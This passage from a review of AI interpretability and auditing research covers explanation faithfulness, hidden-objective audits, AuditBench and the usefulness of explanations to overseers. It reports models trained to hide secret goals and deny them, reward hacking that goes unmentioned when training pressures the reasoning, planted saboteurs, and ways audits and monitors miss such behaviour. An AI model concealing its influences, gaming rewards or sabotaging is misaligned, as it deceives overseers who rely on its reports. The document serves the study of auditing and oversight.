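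The score for notes in the system prompt, where a company puts its standing instructions to a model, barely improved (0.62 to 0.63). This leaves a gap in oversight, since a lender that wanted its model to be stricter with some applicants would probably put the instruction there. Zhou and colleagues put quiz answers in the system prompt, not lending policies, so the result may not apply directly to lending.

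The reader also has to know which part of the output to trust. An alternative method trained Qwen3-8B to state in its reasoning when a suggestion had influenced it. The reasoning then scored 0.74, but the final answer, which is all the user sees, stayed at 0.50. CREDIT trains the final line instead. Among responses whose reasoning included a draft of that line, the share in which the final line contradicted the draft rose from 2% to 26% after CREDIT training. An auditor who read the reasoning and a customer who read the answer could therefore get different explanations.

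### Training on computed targets

CREDIT uses a fixed procedure to decide what the generated text should be, and Doi and colleagues did something similar with attributions. They treated the word chosen by the erasure method as the correct self-explanation and trained the Tulu-2 models to produce it, using 50,000 examples for each task and style of explanation. In the smaller model, the share of sentiment explanations that passed the hiding test rose from 12.0% to 30.0%, close to the ceiling. The share rose from 19.9% to 45.7% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from 24.8% to 19.9% on sorting news stories by topic.

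Models trained to name an important word also became better at rewriting a sentence so that their own verdict would change. Training on the correct verdicts alone had little effect on the explanations, or made them worse. It seems that developers can train a model to generate explanations that reflect its behaviour, at least for simple classification.

But a model trained this way also learns the attribution method's mistakes. Suppose the model gives the review "Terrible acting, awful script" a 97% chance of being negative. Hiding "terrible" might lower the chance only to 96%, because "awful" is still there, and hiding "awful" might have the same effect. If hiding "script" lowered it to 93%, because the text now looked less like a film review, the erasure method would rank "script" as the most important word, and a model trained on this target would learn to give the same answer. The usual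 test wouldn't reveal the problem, because it also hides one word at a time.

CREDIT's definition of influence has the same weakness. Suppose the lender's model reads a loan officer's note and a credit agency's summary, both of which recommend refusal, and would approve the loan if it had neither. If a program removes either document, the other still leads the model to refuse, so neither counts as influential. The "correct" final line would then be that the model relied on nothing. Zhou and colleagues tested prompts with more than one source, but their sources always disagreed, so this situation didn't arise. A program could remove both documents together, but the number of combinations to test doubles with each extra document, as it does for Shapley values.

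Zhou and colleagues warn that a user might take "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge. They recommend that people who use such statements in high-stakes settings also rerun the model without each piece of information. They add that someone could use the same labels to teach a model to hide what influenced it.

### When training acts on the written reasoning

Concealment can also be a side effect of training. Developers often train models on automatically scored tasks. A model may then find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. A model that writes out its reasoning will often mention the shortcut, so the developer may notice it.

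Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates, from an existing training run, what happens when training also acts on the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

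Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

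A lender could easily cause the same problem. Suppose its compliance team trains the model never to mention postcodes in its reasoning or its letters, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. The model might learn to ignore postcodes, or only to stop mentioning them, and the letters would look the same either way. The auditor would have to change the postcode on some applications and see whether the decisions changed.

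This kind of training can also make a good track record out of date, much as replacing the model would. Some models may need little training to leave things out. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody noticed this at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

CREDIT and Google's run both changed what models write about themselves. CREDIT checked the text against the model's behaviour and taught the model to write what was true, but in Google's run the text came to match the behaviour less closely.

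### Putting internal activity into words

If a model can learn to leave things out of what it writes, an auditor may want a description that doesn't depend on the model's own account. One option is to have a second model describe the first model's internal activity in plain words, but Barez and colleagues noted in their survey that the second model often only reconstructs the prompt and guesses. Its description may then sound informative but add nothing the auditor couldn't have worked out by reading the application.

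The comparison with other models' explanations suggests a control for this. An auditor could give another model only the application, ask it to guess what the first model was computing, and credit the activity reader only where it does better than that guess. A stronger test would change the activity but not the text, by replacing the internal values with those from an application with a different postcode. If the description still gave the original postcode, the reader was probably relying on something other than the activity.

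Even an accurate description wouldn't establish which calculation produced an output. Belay (2026) makes this point in *Towards Computational Provenance* about natural language autoencoders, a recent kind of activity reader, and several other methods. Two runs can reach the same answer in different ways, and tests of answers alone can't distinguish them either.

In August 2026, Belay tried to make an internal state leave a detectable mark in the text. The experiment used two very small networks, with about 13,000 and 546,000 parameters, that did arithmetic on four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Belay built them so that every answer had to pass through two internal states, $z_2$ and $z_3$:

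$$z_2 = (a + b + c) \bmod 16, \qquad z_3 = (5z_2 + d) \bmod 16, \qquad y = z_3 \bmod 8$$

Here "mod 16" means the remainder after dividing by 16, and $y$ is the answer. For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), $z_2$ is 4, $z_3$ is 5 and the answer is 5. Belay then ran the same input but replaced $z_2$ with 12. This made $z_3$ 13, and since 13 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8, the answer was still 5. The two runs had the same input and answer but different internal states.

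Trusted software recorded the value of $z_2$ in each run and cryptographically protected the record against changes. The system then wrote short reports containing words that could be swapped without changing the meaning, such as "here" for "now" or "therefore" for "thus". Each value of $z_2$ made a different set of words slightly more likely. A single word choice is weak evidence of the value, but each run produced eight reports with 24 such choices each, so a detector given the 16 patterns could identify which value the run had used.

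Belay tested each network on 128 pairs of runs, then on another 128 that had been sealed in advance. The system passed on every pair with both networks.

This shows that text can contain evidence about a calculation even when the answer gives no clue. But separate software, rather than the networks, added that evidence by reading the state and adjusting the choice of words, so the mark is only as reliable as that software and its secret keys. An auditor with access to the protected record could read $z_2$ directly, so the mark is mainly useful to someone who has the text without the record.

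Belay also designed the states in advance, whereas a language model has no labelled $z_2$. In a further experiment, three small networks learned the same arithmetic perfectly without any instruction about intermediate states. Belay searched one of them with linear probes and found no state that met the requirements, so there was nothing to mark. Even if researchers find suitable states in larger models, a mark would identify only which state occurred, and someone would still have to work out what that state meant for the applicant.

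## Whether explanations help auditors and users

Even an accurate explanation is of little use to an overseer if it doesn't help them find a fault or make a better decision. Researchers can test this by giving people or AI agents the same task, some with the explanation and some without it. The researchers need to know the right answer, so they often plant a fault in a model and ask someone else to find it.

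### A model with a secret goal

For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret goal. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores replies as a human judge might. The researchers invented 52 reward model mistakes, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, and taught Haiku that they were real. They trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited the other five too, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The researchers also trained it never to admit this.

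Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. Three worked out the goal and the list of mistakes, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The best team used a sparse autoencoder to find the key training documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team gave the model a sentence about AI models with concerning behaviours, then looked through the active patterns until it found one that responded to text about reward models' mistakes.

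The researchers found the same documents just as well by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence, although the autoencoder had at first looked like a way to read a model's secrets. The autoencoder did better than searching on the harder question of why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the data for the recipe returned only other recipes, while the patterns active during the recipe included some about reward models. The researchers turned those patterns on and off and confirmed that they made the model add the chocolate.

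Anthropic concludes that this work doesn't yet show whether interpretability helps audits in practice. Four teams is a tiny sample, and a real fault may not have a small set of training documents that explains it.

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

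### AuditBench

Testing tools on one model with one hidden behaviour can't show which tools help in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others depend on context, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

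Sheshadri and colleagues taught models 14 behaviours, each in two ways. They trained some models on example conversations and others on 40,000 invented documents describing the model as behaving this way. They report that, when asked, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained every model to conceal its behaviour, again in two ways. The milder training used replies with the confession edited out, and the stricter training also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. These combinations gave 56 models.

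The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under test in all 13 set-ups, and it had one extra tool in 12 of them. It investigated every model 16 times with each set-up. At the end of each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
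|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied openings for the model to continue as raw text | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts with the start of the model's reply already written | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tool that holds test conversations | 30.9% |
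| Changing internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Each figure averages 896 runs, but they cover only 14 behaviours, so small differences may not hold for other behaviours.

In the three best tools, an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, software runs them all on the model under test, and the agent reads the replies. None of these tools produces an explanation. The same techniques didn't help when the agent had to write the prompts itself, so the improvement came from the auxiliary model. The tools helped mainly with models trained on documents. When these models were asked to continue raw text, their output often revealed what the agent was looking for, and the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time.

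The five interpretability tools helped less. They were a sparse autoencoder, an activity reader that answers questions about internal values, a method that reads likely output words from a model's partial calculation, and two ways of steering the model by changing its internal values. With the milder secrecy training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models trained on conversations. With the stricter training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

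The models that combined example conversations with strict secrecy training were the hardest to audit. Nine of the 12 extra tools made the agent less successful on them, and the best tool added only 2.1 points. An auditor doesn't know beforehand which kind of model they are auditing, so a tool's results on the easier models could give them false confidence.

Interpretability tools did make a large difference in some cases. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when the user brings up specific legislation. In a model trained on documents, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with the activity reader. The autoencoder's active patterns included several about regulation. But the agent succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that generate varied prompts, which don't need access to the model's internals.

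### When the evidence is there but the agent misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output without running an investigation, by asking a language model whether the output contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the agent's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Agents sometimes hardly used the tool they were given. In two-thirds of the runs where agents could ask the model to continue raw text, they never did. Tools also distracted agents in some cases. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many of their questions were about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have.

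The agent also failed to see the significance of good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed patterns for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A poor result can therefore come from the investigator rather than the tool. A more capable agent might have followed up the hint, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. But overseers have to work with the investigators they have, so a tool that only an ideal investigator could use won't help them yet.

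AuditBench can't show how often an audit would wrongly flag a sound model, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent isn't penalised for wrong guesses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test that included two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the harmless ones. This was an easier task because the saboteurs hadn't learned to hide what they were doing.

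### Planted faults and natural ones

A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) taught small language models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

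An activity reader's success still depended heavily on how the quirk was planted. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly to have it, and 16.3% of the time in models that had picked it up by imitating another model's replies. The rate was 10.8% when the quirk was worked into a model's original training data, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. These models had about a billion parameters and trivial quirks, so the percentages probably won't carry over to larger models. But they show that a success rate on planted faults depends partly on the planting method.

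Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. *AuditBench* includes a second set of models, based on Qwen 3 14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these, requiring each to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. Only seven passed, so if an audit finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the behaviour is weak.

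The most direct test used behaviours that nobody had planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd replies to real users' prompts and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 explanations of a short program that picks random numbers. When the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused most of the errors.

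The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would substantially change a particular behaviour in Gemma. Half of the claims were true. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true, once from the conversation alone and again when it could also make up to five calls to a sparse autoencoder or one of two kinds of activity reader. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted faults.

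None of the tools helped in this test. The researchers measured how often Opus rated a true claim above a false one. Across all the settings they tried, the tools changed this rate by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, and every result was compatible with no effect. The result was the same with a second model under test and with two other models in place of Opus. This time the agent doesn't fully explain the failure, since the researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

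Karvonen and colleagues think that planted faults leave an unusual trace. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, that word may be active inside it even when nobody has mentioned it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. The tools tended to mention both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but Opus already had access to both and needed the connection between them. One of the activity readers stated that connection explicitly for only 0.6% of the true claims.

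A lender's model that refuses people because of their postcode would be more like Gemma's mistake than a secret word, because the application includes the postcode and an auditor would expect to see it there.

The result has limits. The tools could only read internal values, not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Most of the behaviours were also simple. Developers often use these tools when they can't run a clean experiment, for example to find out whether a model suspected that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable there, but advise treating any causal claim based on them as "suggestive evidence".

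### Cues that nobody told the user about

Image classifiers provide a similar test for feature attributions. In a well-known success for LIME, its explanations showed that a classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would also work for someone who didn't know what to look for.

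They trained classifiers on images with a *spurious cue*, a detail that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. One cue was a hospital tag pasted onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The others were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images made the model assign more than 85% of them to the category linked to that cue.

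Attribution maps highlighted a cue in images containing it when the researchers knew about the cue and it was easy to see. They worked less well when the cue was a blurred background. An engineer who has only ordinary images without the cue would need the maps to look different for a faulty model and a sound one, but they didn't differ enough to tell the models apart. The maps could also raise false alarms by highlighting a cue that the model ignored.

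In another experiment, 200 people saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend it for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants saw attribution maps, others the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and others scores for how much the model relied on named concepts such as stripes. A control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues but not others. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect the faulty models. Among those who were warned, only the concept scores helped, and only for cues that were easy to see.

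These results may depend more on the reader than on the explanation. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, then used explanations from 70 models in each group to teach the classifier to tell the groups apart. On the remaining models, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time with attribution maps and 80–89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

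Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier study's use of a standard image-similarity score to compare maps from faulty and sound models. They made artificial maps, some that pointed to the cue perfectly and others that were pure noise. On ordinary images, the perfect maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, so the score was nearly the same for the best possible explanation and a useless one.

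So the explanations did contain information that people missed. But the classifier had learned from 140 labelled models, all involving the same cue, while an auditor looking for an unknown fault has no such examples. The images also showed simple shapes, so a stripe or square stood out much more than it would in an X-ray.

### Confidence without accuracy

An explanation can do harm if it makes people more confident in their decisions without improving them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking whether an AI agent's answers were correct. The interface had no effect on how often people were right, but it raised their confidence by 0.56 standard deviations. Confidence rose most, by 0.85 standard deviations, when users accepted a wrong answer. The interface also saved time, especially for people who spotted an error.

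Older experiments found similar problems. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations and did not improve the combined performance of person and AI. Jesus and colleagues found the same year that people were less accurate with LIME or SHAP explanations than with the raw data alone. Ajwani and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations written by language models can keep people trusting wrong answers.

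Some of this may happen because people respond to being given any explanation at all. Researchers test for this with a *placebo explanation*, which looks like an explanation but gives no relevant information. Shymanski and colleagues reported in 2025 that users found placebo explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

Lukassen and colleagues ran their own placebo test with a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the SHAP values for 60 weeks into short narratives. The same two models then acted as the readers and made 2,730 judgments over five experiments, so people may react differently to the explanations. In the placebo test, each reader saw the forecast and its SHAP values, estimated the size of the forecast's error, and gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

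| Narrative shown | Correct estimates | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The narrative for that week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| A narrative for a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither narrative clearly improved accuracy. The real narrative raised confidence slightly, and the wrong one seems to have done so too, although its effect fell just short of statistical significance. Readers could have noticed that the wrong narrative didn't match the correct SHAP values in front of them. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text matters more than its content. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but a rise in confidence of about 0.1 on a five-point scale is weak evidence.

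More seriously, another of their experiments found that narratives made readers miss more bad forecasts. They altered the model's inputs so that recent electricity use looked far too low in cold weeks and far too high in warm ones, which made the forecasts unreliable. When asked whether each forecast was reliable, readers caught 30% of the bad ones without a narrative and 15% with one. The narratives correctly described the SHAP values, which correctly described the model's calculation. But neither narrator warned that the inputs made no sense for the season, and a fluent account of the calculation made the forecast seem normal.

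The same thing could happen with a loan applicant unlike anyone in the lender's data. The attribution would be correct and the summary well written, so a loan officer might be less likely to question the score.

Explanations don't always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, about 208 people made decisions with an AI system's advice. Some saw an explanation of the advice, some saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and some saw neither. Average confidence was 5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 out of 7, and the groups relied on the system about equally. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions. Explanations about fairness made the decisions fairer, but people agreed with the AI about as often with them (57%) as without them (59%), and their confidence hardly changed. These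 results don't establish what other kinds of explanation would do, or whether the same explanations would have the same effects in other tasks.

Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative, so that fluent prose can't obscure it. A warning would probably lower people's confidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users were less confident when a forecast came with a display of its uncertainty. But their confidence wasn't significantly related to how well they did the task, so lowering people's confidence won't necessarily improve their decisions.
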